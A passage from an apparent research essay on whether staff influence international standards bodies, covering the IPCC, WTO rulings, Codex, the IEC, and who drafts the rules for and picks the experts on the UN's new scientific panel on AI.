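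For the seventh assessment, the United States hosted the mitigation unit until early 2025. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported in February that NASA had ended the unit's contract and that the State Department's delegation would not travel to that month's Panel session in China. Nine of the unit's ten staff were American, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from Attending Latest IPCC Meeting*. The co-chair, Katherine Calvin, lost her job as NASA's chief scientist but kept her elected post at the IPCC. Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* counts 222 scientists in her group, including 15 other American researchers. One government could close the unit within weeks, but it couldn't remove an official the Panel had elected.

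A replacement has developed at the other co-chair's institution in Malaysia. The IPCC added a budget line of about 905,000 Swiss francs for a mitigation unit there, funded by Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States (IPCC, 2025). The American share came from US contributions for 2023 and 2024, when the previous government was in office. A dozen governments now support TSUs in some way, including China, Singapore and Pakistan. When several donors fund a unit, each ministry has less influence over it. The Secretariat may gain a little influence, since it negotiates the funding agreements.

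In January 2026 the United States announced that it would withdraw from the IPCC, according to an IPCC statement. The country had supplied about 30 per cent of all contributions to the IPCC's trust fund since 1989. Contributions in 2025 totalled 3.8 million francs, while spending was 6.9 million.

### The Secretariat's failed bid for scientists

The Secretariat tried to become more involved in the reports between the fourth assessment, in 2007, and the fifth. In 2008 the Panel set up a group to review the Secretariat's staffing, because nearly everyone agreed that the office had too much work. Renate Christ, then Secretary, proposed two science officers. They would have supported subjects that cut across the three Working Groups and helped to check the reports' "grey literature", meaning sources such as government and company papers that haven't been through a journal's peer review.

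The review group rejected the proposal, saying that the TSUs already provided the scientific expertise and that the Secretariat should look after administration and the quality of procedures. The proposal had also brought the Secretariat into conflict with TSU staff, who saw the work as theirs. The rejection is fairly good evidence that the Secretariat lacked influence, because it wanted something specific and governments turned it down when they had a real choice.

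In early 2010 newspapers reported that the fourth assessment had wrongly said Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim that went back to grey literature, in this case a campaign group's report. The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council blamed the Secretariat and the Chair for responding slowly to the error. Christ asked for two science officers only after the fourth assessment was published, so they could not have prevented this mistake, though they might have caught a similar one in a later report.

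The InterAcademy review recommended stronger management, including an executive committee and an elected executive director to lead the Secretariat. The Panel set up the committee in 2011 but kept the existing post of Secretary. The Secretary and the heads of the TSUs attend the committee as advisers. Governments also adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, a procedure for correcting errors, and a communications strategy.

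The Secretariat made the most of the last of these. It now handles media requests and public events for the whole IPCC, and in October 2025 it arranged media training that 22 Bureau members attended. It also registers claims of error and passes them to the scientists responsible. It received four such claims between that October and March 2026. The office has grown from about half a dozen people to 17, but hardly any of the extra work has involved it more in deciding what the reports say.

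Members now dispute even the Secretariat's meeting records. At the Panel's session in Bangkok in March 2026, Germany and France wanted the draft reports of earlier sessions to name the countries that had taken each position. Saudi Arabia opposed saying how many speakers had supported a view, arguing that every member's view counts equally. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) records that the Panel put off approving the reports of three sessions. When members check each line of a record for how it affects their interests, its writer has little room to shape it.

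### A timetable that governments won't settle

The longest dispute of the seventh assessment is over when to publish. Under the Paris Agreement, countries review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", and the second ends at the UN climate conference in late 2028. One group of governments wants all three main reports published in time for it. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal in wanting to publish at least one of them later.

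Each side says it is defending fairness. Kenya called a slower schedule a "great equaliser" because authors and agencies in developing countries have fewer staff to meet tight deadlines, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*. India argued that the IPCC has no formal duty to time its reports for the stocktake. Small island states reply that they need the science before the stocktake. Some governments may also prefer a stocktake without a new report on how to cut emissions, though they don't say so.

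In Addis Ababa in October 2026, the Panel failed for the sixth session running. The talks did produce four options, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
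| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, so only the physical science report would be ready for it under any of the four options. The dispute is about whether the other two reports could reach ministers before the final negotiations.

The Panel resumed online in early December and agreed a budget for 2027, but it deferred the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, told *Le Figaro* that the IPCC's own announcement was optimistic, even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reported that Jim Skea, the IPCC Chair, had warned that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of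 2026. If he was right, the governments that wanted a later date have largely got one without having to persuade the others, because the Panel decides by consensus and each failure to agree moved the likely date back.

Control of the agenda didn't help the leaders much. Skea had left the timetable off the provisional agenda in Bangkok because he saw no flexibility among governments. Saudi Arabia, India, China and others objected, and by that afternoon the Panel had added it. India also complained that the executive committee had ignored its proposals. Bureau members and staff could propose schedules, but a determined group of governments could still block those schedules or reopen the subject.

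### One tonne of methane

Governments control schedules and summaries. Benchmarks are a different matter, because most delegates meet them only after a chapter team has settled the science. The most widely used IPCC benchmark is probably the global warming potential (GWP), which converts other greenhouse gases into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide:

GWP = heat that 1 kilogram of a gas traps over a chosen period ÷ heat that 1 kilogram of carbon dioxide traps over the same period

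The period matters because gases leave the atmosphere at different speeds. A kilogram of methane initially traps about 120 times as much heat as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, including its side effects on ozone and water vapour. But its effect fades with an average lifetime of about 11.8 years. Over a century, it adds up to the same as 11.8 years at full strength, and over 20 years to about 9.6 years at full strength. Carbon dioxide fades far more slowly, so the figures for it are about 52.5 and 14.3 years. One tonne of methane therefore equals:

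- 120 × 11.8 ÷ 52.5, or about 27 tonnes of carbon dioxide, over 100 years;
- 120 × 9.6 ÷ 14.3, or about 81 tonnes of carbon dioxide, over 20 years.

These are very close to the sixth assessment's values for methane from sources such as cattle and rice fields. The values for methane from fossil fuels are slightly higher because it leaves extra carbon dioxide behind when it breaks down.

Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2 million tonnes of methane a year. On the 100-year measure, its total is 154 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and methane makes up 35 per cent. On the 20-year measure, the total is 262 million tonnes, and methane makes up 62 per cent. If everyone used the 20-year measure, countries with many cattle or leaky gas pipes would look much worse, and coal-burning countries would look relatively better. Physics can't settle which period is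 right, because the choice depends on how much one cares about warming in the next few decades compared with later warming.

The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, gave global warming potentials for 20, 100 and 500 years. For methane they were 63, 21 and 9. Keith Shine, a British atmospheric scientist, and his co-authors described the three periods as candidates for discussion, with no special significance, and included the calculation partly to show how hard it was to compare gases. In 1997, governments needed a single number for each gas for the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding emission limits, and they chose the 100-year values. In 2018 they chose 100 years again for reporting under the Paris Agreement, with a methane value of 28 from the fifth assessment.

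Authors created the options and governments chose among them. There is little sign that staff in Geneva or in the British unit that supported the 1990 report influenced the choice. The authors had more influence than they intended, because negotiators picked the middle of three numbers that happened to be in print. If the chapter had listed 20, 50 and 100 years, the treaty might now use 50. Later IPCC authors have said clearly that the choice involves value judgements, and the sixth assessment didn't recommend any one measure. But national targets, carbon markets and company reports all use the 100-year value, and changing it would mean recalculating most of them.

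### Scenarios from a small group of modellers

A mitigation scenario is a computer-modelled possible path for the world's energy, land use and emissions, often designed to keep warming below a given level. Governments use sets of these scenarios to judge whether their plans go far enough. For example, the sixth assessment found that in scenarios that hold warming to about 1.5 degrees, emissions fall by 43 per cent between 2019 and 2030. Countries repeated that figure in their first global stocktake, in 2023.

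The IPCC used to produce scenarios itself. A special report in 2000 contained 40 scenarios from six modelling teams. In 2006 the Panel decided that outside researchers should develop future scenarios and the IPCC would only assess them. Modelling teams set up a consortium the following year to coordinate the work. Much of this work now happens in model comparison projects, in which several teams answer the same question, such as the cheapest way to stay within a fixed total of carbon dioxide emissions. The European Union's research programmes have paid for several of the largest projects.

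The Sixth Assessment Report collected more than 2,000 scenarios in a database at IIASA, a research institute near Vienna. It excluded those that strayed too far from recorded emissions or energy use, and 1,202 of the rest had enough detail to estimate the warming. Of these, 97 kept it to 1.5 degrees with little or no overshoot. The 43 per cent is the median of those 97.

A median gives every run one vote, so it depends on who submits the most. Suppose four teams each submit two runs with a cut of 35 per cent by 2030, and a fifth team submits ten runs with a cut of 50 per cent. The median of the 18 runs is 50 per cent. If each team has one vote, the median is 35. (The numbers are invented, but teams really do submit very different numbers of runs.)

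Gusheva and Lilliestam, in *Who is in the driver's seat of IPCC evidence for mitigation policy?*, reviewed the summaries for policymakers from all six mitigation reports. They found that half of the content in the latest summaries rests on model comparison projects, and that this share has risen over time. Only a limited number of models take part in these projects, and outsiders find their assumptions hard to check. Gusheva and Lilliestam conclude that the modellers involved have a disproportionate influence on climate policy.

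Their count, which they presented as a conference paper, shows how much the summaries depend on these models, but not that other evidence would have led to different advice. Governments ask for dated global numbers, and few other methods produce them, so demand may explain part of the rise. Still, the modelling teams mattered most for this benchmark. They decided which scenarios existed, and some of their members were also IPCC authors who decided how to present them. Governments made this possible in 2006 by handing over the task. TSU staff helped to run the collection, but this gave them little influence over a model's assumptions, such as the price of solar panels.

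### Counting emissions with help from Japan

Most calculations in the IPCC's inventory guidelines multiply the amount of an activity by an emission factor, which is the gas released per unit of that activity. A country with 1 million dairy cows, for instance, multiplies that number by the methane an average cow belches in a year. Richer countries usually measure their own factors, but a country without data can use a default from the guidelines.

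In the 2006 guidelines, the default for a dairy cow is 46 kilograms of methane a year in Africa and 117 in Western Europe, mainly because European cows eat more and produce more milk. For 1 million cows, the African default gives 46,000 tonnes of methane and the Western European default gives 117,000, equivalent to about 1.3 million and 3.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at a global warming potential of 28. An African country whose farmers switch to larger, better-fed cows could underreport its emissions for years if it kept using the default.

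The work began in the early 1990s with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the International Energy Agency, both in Paris. In 1999 a unit at the Institute for Global Environmental Strategies, near Tokyo, took over the technical support. Japan has paid for it ever since, spending about 41 million francs up to 2024, based on figures in the IPCC budget paper. Its annual payments fell from 2 million francs in 2010 to 1 million in 2024, probably mostly because the yen weakened. One of the task force's two co-chairs has always been a Japanese expert.

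This unit is unusual among TSUs because it hasn't moved or started afresh with each assessment. It organises the author meetings and maintains a database of emission factors and the software that countries can use to compile their inventories. A small ministry with one inventory officer will probably accept whatever the software offers. If any IPCC staff have gained influence by staying in place while others come and go, they probably work in this unit.

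But expert authors write the guidelines, and an editorial board of outside specialists decides which new factors enter the database. The task force's elected leaders, with the unit's support, chose authors for the coming report on carbon removal from 559 nominees. Governments failed to agree on that report's outline in Hangzhou in early 2025, mostly because of disputes over methods that remove carbon from the sea. They settled it in Lima that October.

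Authors have therefore had the most influence over the numbers themselves, and governments over their official use, since the Kyoto Protocol and then the Paris Agreement required countries to use IPCC methods. There is no record of the Japanese unit pushing a factor up or down. It more likely influences which gaps get attention first, which data the software contains, and whose questions get answered, but nobody seems to have studied this closely.

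## How much do secretariats decide, compared with states, committees and companies?

In most standards bodies, governments, committees and companies probably decide more than the permanent staff do. Staff can have real influence where the subject is technical and the people they serve have little time. The ITU, Codex and the IPCC are only three of hundreds of organisations, so they cannot show how common this is. Researchers have therefore tried to measure staff influence across many decisions, and two of these researchers identified staff by their writing style.

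### Why influence is hard to measure

Political scientists broadly agree that secretariats have some influence on policy. How to define and reliably observe that influence is still an open question (Bauer, Ege and Wagner, 2022, *Conditions of Influence*).

Staff influence is hard to measure partly because staff anticipate what members will accept. On the agenda-setter model's ten-point scale of strictness, an officer who wants 9 but expects members to stop at 6 drafts a 6, and they adopt it unchanged. A colleague who also wants 9 drafts a 9, and members reduce it to 6. A researcher who compares drafts with final texts would count the first case as a complete success and the second as a failure, although the outcome is the same.

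Staff also have reasons to keep quiet about their work. In about 2005, the WTO stopped naming the officials who helped with each trade dispute. Tommaso Soave, a former WTO lawyer, describes "collective denial" about what such officials do. A secretariat asking for money has the opposite incentive, so its reports may exaggerate its importance.

A third problem is that scholars interested in influence tend to study the offices known for it. Suppose staff shape 10 of 100 decisions, and a researcher studies eight of those ten and two of the others. She will find influence in 80 per cent of her cases, although staff shape 10 per cent of all the decisions.

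### Comparing secretariats

Frank Biermann and Bernd Siebenhüner led the best-known comparison of environmental secretariats, published as a book in 2009. It covered nine offices, including the small secretariats of the treaties on ozone, climate, biodiversity and desertification and the environment staff of the World Bank. It assessed whether each office had changed what people knew, how negotiations went and what countries were able to do. The study found that every office had some influence, but the amount differed considerably between offices with similar mandates. The climate secretariat, which serves talks with enormous economic stakes, had little room to act on its own. The ozone secretariat was also small but had won governments' trust.

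*Means of Bureaucratic Influence* (Bauer, Eckhard and colleagues) calls this study probably the most systematic attempt to explain the influence of environmental secretariats through formal factors such as their mandates. The study found that staff culture and leadership also mattered. Its definition of influence is too broad, however. If spreading information counts, it is hard to find a secretariat without influence, as *Under what conditions does bureaucracy matter* (Ege, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) points out.

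Ege and colleagues set a stricter test for 17 decisions at FAO, WHO, the International Labour Organization and UNESCO. Staff had to have a clear preference and act on it, and the final text had to match that preference in a way the researchers could trace to what the staff did. The researchers then scored each decision on four conditions:

- whether staff could form views of their own;
- whether staff had the formal powers and money to act on those views;
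- whether the subject was technically complex;
- whether members disagreed about it.

They looked for combinations of conditions that went with influence, rather than estimating the average effect of each condition. Staff at all four organisations could influence policy in favourable circumstances. When a decision was both complex and contested, even a secretariat with little autonomy could influence it, presumably because divided members needed a compromise and few of them could design one. In other cases it helped if staff could form their own views, which let them define the problem early through conferences, invited speakers and published research. ITU staff used workshops in a similar way. Formal powers made little difference by themselves.

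This is better evidence than a set of admiring case studies, but it is limited. Four conditions can combine in 16 ways, so 17 decisions give about one case per combination, and misjudging a single case could change the pattern. Ege and colleagues warn against generalising beyond organisations like these. The ractopamine limits were also complex and contested, but staff could not broker an agreement on them.

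### Who writes the WTO's rulings?

The most precise measurement of staff work comes from WTO disputes between governments. Three panellists, often current or former trade diplomats, hear each case part-time and sign the report. In *WTO Rulings and the Veil of Anonymity*, Pauwelyn and Pelc tested who writes these reports, using disputes from roughly the WTO's first ten years, when it still named the staff involved.

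They first extracted the legal reasoning from each report and measured the similarity of all 5,146 pairs of reports on a scale from 0 to 1. If panellists do the writing, reports that share a panellist should resemble each other more than other pairs do. Their estimates imply an average similarity of about 0.058 for reports with nobody in common, 0.068 for reports that share a panellist and 0.093 for reports that share a member of staff. After they controlled for the legal subject, sharing a panellist made no detectable difference, but sharing a member of staff still did.

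Their second method resembles the way scholars have tried to settle who wrote the unsigned Federalist Papers. Pauwelyn and Pelc collected academic articles by panellists and staff and profiled each person's writing habits, such as how often they use certain common words or strings of letters. A program then compared these profiles with the reports in 23 disputes. It produced 69 clear attributions, 62 to staff and 7 to panellists. These come from four versions of the test run on the same disputes, so they do not represent 69 separate reports. When tried on people who had not worked on a case, the program wrongly named one of them in 1.4 per cent of 1,248 tests.

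The method could only cover panels whose chair had published articles. Such chairs are probably more able than most to write a report themselves, so staff may write even more on other panels. The staff's style was clearest in disputes with many legal claims and in those that other governments had joined out of concern for the rules in general.

Besides drafting, staff propose panellists, prepare questions for the hearings and sit in on the private deliberations, according to *Who Guards the "Guardians of the System"?* (2022), by the same two authors. Before the panellists first meet to discuss a case, staff send them an "issues paper" that sets out the facts, the questions to decide and the relevant past rulings. The parties never see it. Staff also approve the number of days for which panellists can claim a fee. The official guideline allows 34.5 days for a whole case, including three to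 five for reviewing drafts and none for writing them, while the average case takes 454 days.

Governments partly chose this arrangement. In 1981 a panel ruled on Spanish soybean oil and made such plain legal errors that even Spain, which had won, was worried. Members rejected the ruling. They then hired lawyers to help the diplomats on panels avoid such errors, rather than replacing the diplomats with professional judges. The legal office began with three lawyers. By the end of 1999 the WTO's three legal units had 37 staff between them, and by 2018 they had 90.

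The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals, is also a rare case where staff influence seems to have grown over time. In the 1990s its members wrote most of the drafts, and the staff sat behind them at meetings. As members came and went, staff began to write the papers and drafts and to sit at the table. In December 2019 the body's chair called for the staff director to resign, alleging that he steered members towards rulings that matched his own views. By then the United States had blocked so many appointments that the body could no longer work, and the WTO dismantled the body's secretariat soon afterwards.

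### The replies

Few critics deny that staff do much of the writing. Pieter Jan Kuijper, a former director of the WTO's legal division, wrote that insiders already knew this. In *Some Remarks on “Who writes the Rulings of the World Trade Organization?”* (2019), he blames governments for appointing part-time adjudicators on low pay, and would rather make those posts full-time than weaken the staff. He also notes that panels and the Appellate Body disagreed for years about "zeroing", a way of calculating duties on goods sold too cheaply abroad. Staff assisted both, so they evidently did not impose a single view.

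Steinbach (2022), in *Are the Fingerprints of WTO Staff on Panel Rulings a Problem?*, objects that writing style cannot reveal whose ideas a ruling contains, since a panel might decide every point and then ask a lawyer to write it up. This seriously limits the evidence under the strict definition of influence, because Pauwelyn and Pelc did not show that the staff caused any government to win or lose a case. They answer that wording matters in law, especially when later panels rely on earlier rulings. That is reasonable, but it is a better argument for staff influence over wording than over verdicts.

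Gabrielle Marceau, who worked in the WTO Secretariat, and Akshaya Venkataraman stress in *Unmasking the Phantom of the Opera* (2022) that governments keep control. The parties to a dispute can oppose a proposed panellist or agree on panellists without the staff's help. Marceau and Venkataraman also report that when the Secretariat was short of lawyers, it suggested that several cases go ahead without staff assistance, but each time the governments preferred to wait. Claussen, in *Old & New Dispute Secretariats*, writes that staff in other international dispute bodies do much the same work as the WTO's. Where a trade agreement provides no such staff, panellists have complained of having to build the support from scratch.

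So members knew about the work and wanted it. Staff can still change a ruling that members welcome, but the result is hard to describe as a secretariat escaping control.

### What trade disputes can show about standards

The WTO case shows that part-time experts can come to depend on full-time staff even when the experts formally decide. This pattern probably applies best to small expert groups that meet briefly and rely on staff for their papers. JECFA and the IPCC are less similar to the WTO case than they first appear, because their outside experts write most of the text themselves.

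The evidence from WTO panels applies less well to a meeting of governments. A panel has three members, deliberates in secret and must produce a ruling. A Codex committee may have delegates from a hundred countries, who see the draft months in advance and can leave the question open for years. Adoption is also easier at the WTO, where a panel report is adopted unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. A few determined governments can stop a Codex standard. In the agenda-setter model, the WTO's drafters therefore have a much stronger position than those at Codex.

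Codex and the IPCC, though, keep successive drafts and the comments on them, so researchers can often trace a sentence to the government, author or officer who proposed it without guessing from style.

### Committees of government experts

Committees of government delegates may matter more than staff, even where there is almost no secretariat. Giesen, Gehring and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Specialized Committees of International Organizations an Important Source of Organizational Autonomy*. Governments send specialists to committees with narrow subjects, because a generalist would struggle to argue with the other delegates. The specialists have similar training, so they tend to agree on which solutions are technically sound and drop the rest. Their text then goes to senior officials, who know less about the subject and have little reason to reopen the text, since most changes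 would help one government at another's expense. The final decision can therefore differ from what the same governments would have agreed if senior officials had negotiated it themselves.

Giesen and colleagues studied how common these conditions are in 20 financial and environmental bodies, most of which have small secretariats or none. More than two-thirds of the committees consisted of expert officials from member governments, and about a tenth of independent experts. Most committees dealt with a single task, and only about one in ten could take final decisions. The conditions are therefore widespread, but the study does not show that committees changed any outcomes.

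The researchers studied one decision of OSPAR, through which 15 European countries and the EU protect the north-east Atlantic. It has a secretariat of 14 people. In 2016 the campaign group BirdLife International proposed a protected area of about 600,000 square kilometres, larger than France, where satellite tracking had shown that seabirds gather to feed. A group of government marine experts concluded that life near the surface depends on the seabed. Denmark, Iceland and Norway wanted to leave the seabed out, partly to keep the option of exploiting it. They could have blocked the decision, and in 2021 ministers protected only the water. The ministers also agreed to review the question, and they added the seabed in 2023 after another scientific study.

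A simple bargaining theory would have predicted that the reluctant countries would win and the matter would end in 2021. The committee's findings made those countries' position harder to defend. However, France, Germany, Portugal and the Netherlands were also pressing for the seabed, and BirdLife supplied the idea and much of the data. The committee probably affected the result, but Giesen and colleagues selected the case because it fitted their theory, so it cannot show how often committees have such an effect.

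Codex committees and ITU study groups broadly match the description, but many of their specialists work for companies, which makes it hard to separate the committees' influence from industry's.

### Who attends Codex meetings

Participant lists show who had the chance to influence a standard. In 1993 the National Food Alliance, a British coalition of consumer and health groups, published a count of nearly 2,600 participants in Codex meetings between 1989 and 1991. About a quarter represented industry and about 1% represented public-interest groups. Nestlé sent more people than most countries did. The alliance criticized Codex, and the count is old, but the imbalance was too large to be the result of counting errors.

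Companies attend through trade associations, which are observers that may speak but not vote, and through employees whom governments include in their own delegations. The second route is probably more valuable to companies, because the government's position then reflects their advice. Governments choose their own delegates, so the secretariat has little control over this. FAO and WHO have run a trust fund since 2003 that helps poorer countries take part, which is one of the few ways their staff can affect who attends.

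More recent studies have followed individual standards. In 2023, after about a decade of work, Codex finished revising its standard for follow-up formula, which covers milk products for older babies and toddlers. New Zealand, a major exporter of milk powder, led the drafting between sessions. Health groups and some governments wanted the text to refer to WHO's code on marketing breast-milk substitutes, and exporters resisted. Australian researchers led by Monique Boatwright found that rich countries and the formula industry took part far more than poorer countries and health groups did.

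Anne Marie Thow of the University of Sydney and her colleagues found a similar imbalance in the talks on front-of-pack labels, such as star ratings and the black warning signs used in Chile and Mexico, with industry heavily involved and public health bodies much less so. The guidelines that Codex adopted in 2021 set general principles and let each government choose its type of label. This was better for companies that dislike warning signs than a recommendation to use them. But governments that already used different labels and needed consensus would probably have agreed on similar text even without companies taking part.

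Attendance is weak evidence of influence, because companies send more people when they have more at stake and may still not get the outcome they want. Absence is better evidence of a lack of influence, because a government that sends nobody cannot propose an amendment.

### Bargaining at the International Electrotechnical Commission

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has written standards for electrical equipment since 1906. Its members are national committees, which usually bring together a country's companies, officials and test laboratories. A central office in Geneva manages the process, but national committees supply the secretaries of the technical committees, much as governments host Codex committees and IPCC support units. A final draft passes if two-thirds of the actively participating countries vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

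Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies in several rich countries about the IEC and its sister body, ISO, for their 2011 book *The New Global Rulers*. European companies got what they wanted more often than American ones, although the United States had the larger economy and plenty of engineers. Büthe and Mattli attribute this to each European country having one national body that gathers companies' views early and speaks for them. American standards bodies competed with one another, and companies often learned of a proposal too late to change it.

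Influence seems to depend partly on how well members organise at home. Market power also matters, because a country whose companies will make most of a product can credibly threaten to ignore a standard it dislikes. Delegates have to argue in technical terms, which limits open threats, but they all know whose companies make the equipment. The central office has no market power and no vote. Büthe and Mattli relied on companies' own accounts of their success, so their results are better for comparing countries than for measuring what staff did.

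### When staff matter most

The table shows how well the evidence supports each condition. A rating of "moderate" means at least one good case or comparison supports the condition and no strong evidence contradicts it.

| Staff matter more when... | Best evidence | Main weakness | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people who decide work part-time and staff work full-time | WTO panel reports | Shows who wrote the text, not that verdicts changed | Strong for drafting, weak for outcomes |
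| Members have no draft or data of their own | The ITU's index of digital development, whose weights staff and outside experts chose | One index, and members later had it redesigned | Moderate |
| Few members have a strong interest in the subject yet | The ITU's first AI summit | Companies and the Swiss government also supported it | Moderate |
| Staff can form and defend their own views | 17 decisions at four UN agencies, and the comparison of environmental secretariats | Few cases, and rather broad measures | Moderate |
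| The subject is complex and members are divided | The same 17 decisions | Staff could not settle the ractopamine dispute | Weak |
| Staff have served longer than members | Insiders' accounts of the Appellate Body | The Codex and IPCC secretariats are also old but gained little | Weak |

Long service gets a low grade because the Appellate Body's secretariat differed from the others in more ways than age. Its staff served a few part-time members who changed every few years, worked to a 90-day deadline and had to master thousands of pages of past rulings. The Codex and IPCC secretariats had as much time to gain influence, but they served governments that could call on their own ministries, outside scientists and host-funded units.

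## Who drafts and picks experts for the new international AI bodies?

WTO lawyers came to write much of the panel reports because the people who formally decided the cases worked part-time. The new international AI bodies also rely on part-time experts, so their staff could gain influence in the same way. So far, staff influence has varied. UN officials screened the candidates for the UN's scientific panel on AI, but the panel's members probably shaped its first report much more than the officials did. European Union officials formally control the rules and tasks of a similar panel. One scientist makes most of these choices for an international report on AI safety, which Britain supports.

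### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General convened a temporary group of experts, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI. The group proposed a scientific panel and a global forum on AI governance, and governments agreed to both in September 2024. The office that served the group now coordinates the panel's secretariat. This resembles the pattern Tana Johnson described, in which existing staff help design new bodies. However, governments spent most of 2025 negotiating the details themselves.

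The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (August 2025) gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. They publish one report a year, plus briefs on single topics when they see a need. They can't set rules or standards, but those who do may well borrow the panel's definitions and figures.

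The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly forum of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and draft a summary. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second, in New York in May 2027.

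These two ambassadors also have to find "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance before governments review the arrangement in September 2027. *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, describes how successive drafts weakened the planned result from a General Assembly resolution on AI governance to a declaration and then to these understandings. Saint Kitts and Nevis has about 50,000 people and few diplomats, so its ambassador will probably need more help from UN staff than the Korean one.

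### Who would provide the secretariat?

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations and issued the drafts. Successive drafts differed on who would choose the experts and who would support them.

| Text (2025) | Who chooses the experts | Who provides the secretariat |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | A selection committee, after open nominations | An office within the UN, working with UN agencies |
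| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts and the General Assembly elects 40 advisers | The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), the ITU and UNESCO, all by name |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20, half elected by governments and half appointed by the Secretary-General | The same three |
| Second revision, 4 June | The Secretary-General proposes a closed list of 40 and the General Assembly appoints them | No office named |
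| Third revision, 24 June, to the adopted text, 26 August | The same, without the word "closed" | UN-wide staff, including those of the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI |

ODET is part of the UN's central Secretariat, and its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, reports to the Secretary-General. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on behalf of 134 developing countries, explains why ODET's name disappeared. He writes that governments were unwilling to give it the secretariat because they wanted to draw on the wider expertise of the working group and limit the UN's role to administration. They also distrusted UN bodies, which were fighting over mandates as donor money shrank, lobbying governments to strengthen their own, and giving self-interested advice on procedure.

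ODET got the role anyway. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, Gill and ODET coordinate a secretariat that includes staff from the ITU and UNESCO. ODET, the ITU and UNESCO are the three bodies in the zero draft.

Oweke is only one negotiator, and the second revision was shorter throughout, so its drafters may have dropped the names to save words or avoid an argument. But the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the third revision, added the working group and still left ODET out, which fits Oweke's account better. The final text therefore included the ITU and UNESCO, which lead the working group, but did not require ODET to coordinate.

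If Oweke is right, UN officials ended up with a role that many governments had tried not to give them, which is fairly good evidence of influence. But the governments could have prevented this with one sentence in the resolution. Instead, they asked the Secretary-General to arrange "appropriate" support without spending new money, and he turned to an office he already had.

### Forty members from 2,600 applicants

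Anyone could apply to join the panel between 25 September and 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did, about 65 for each seat. At the IPCC, governments first filter out many candidates. For this panel, the Secretary-General had to give due consideration to governments' nominations, but governments could not keep anyone out.

Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* reports that the ITU, UNESCO and ODET reviewed the candidates. Reading 2,600 applications for ten minutes each takes more than 400 hours, so whoever did the first screening had a large say in who got a closer look. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, none could work for the UN, and the list had to balance regions and sexes. The panel has 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions. Oweke counts four members whose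 main job is at a large American technology company.

In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' record of the meeting. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States had asked for the vote because it thought the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Two Americans serve on the panel despite their government's vote.

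Ukraine objected to the Russian candidate's ties to state institutions, but the Assembly was voting on all 40 names together, which was close to the take-it-or-leave-it offer in the agenda-setter model. Rejecting the list would have left no panel five months before its first report was due, so the Secretary-General could probably have won approval for many different lists. With 65 applicants per seat, several hundred people may have been well qualified, and another team of reviewers following the same rules could easily have picked a different 40.

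UN staff had more control over the choice of experts here than the Codex and IPCC secretariats have over theirs. The final list does not show whether they used that control to favour any view of AI.

The length of the experts' terms may also give the staff more influence. The zero draft would have given some experts a shorter first term so that membership changed gradually. The adopted resolution ends all 40 terms on 11 February 2029 and does not mention renewal. Unless many members return, the staff will be almost the only people still there who remember how the first panel worked.

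### Who wrote the working rules, and who pays?

Governments did not agree on how the UN panel should work, so they left most of the details out of the resolution. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, all member states together decide the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. Developing countries had wanted governments to have a modest way to guide the UN panel, but richer countries firmly opposed it. The panel's leaders, of whom there may be up to five, were therefore left to write the rules. At their first meeting, in March 2026, the panel's members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

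The experts formally make their own rules, but Oweke notes that most of the 40 don't know UN politics and procedure well and meet mainly online. They probably ask the secretariat how other UN panels handle a problem, and may adopt its answer as a rule.

Governments provided no new money, so the panel relies on donors. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation linked to eBay's founder. The panel could not have done its work without them, but it has not said how much each gave. Unlike governments that host an IPCC Technical Support Unit, none of the three governments has its own unit inside the secretariat, so they probably have less day-to-day contact with the work.

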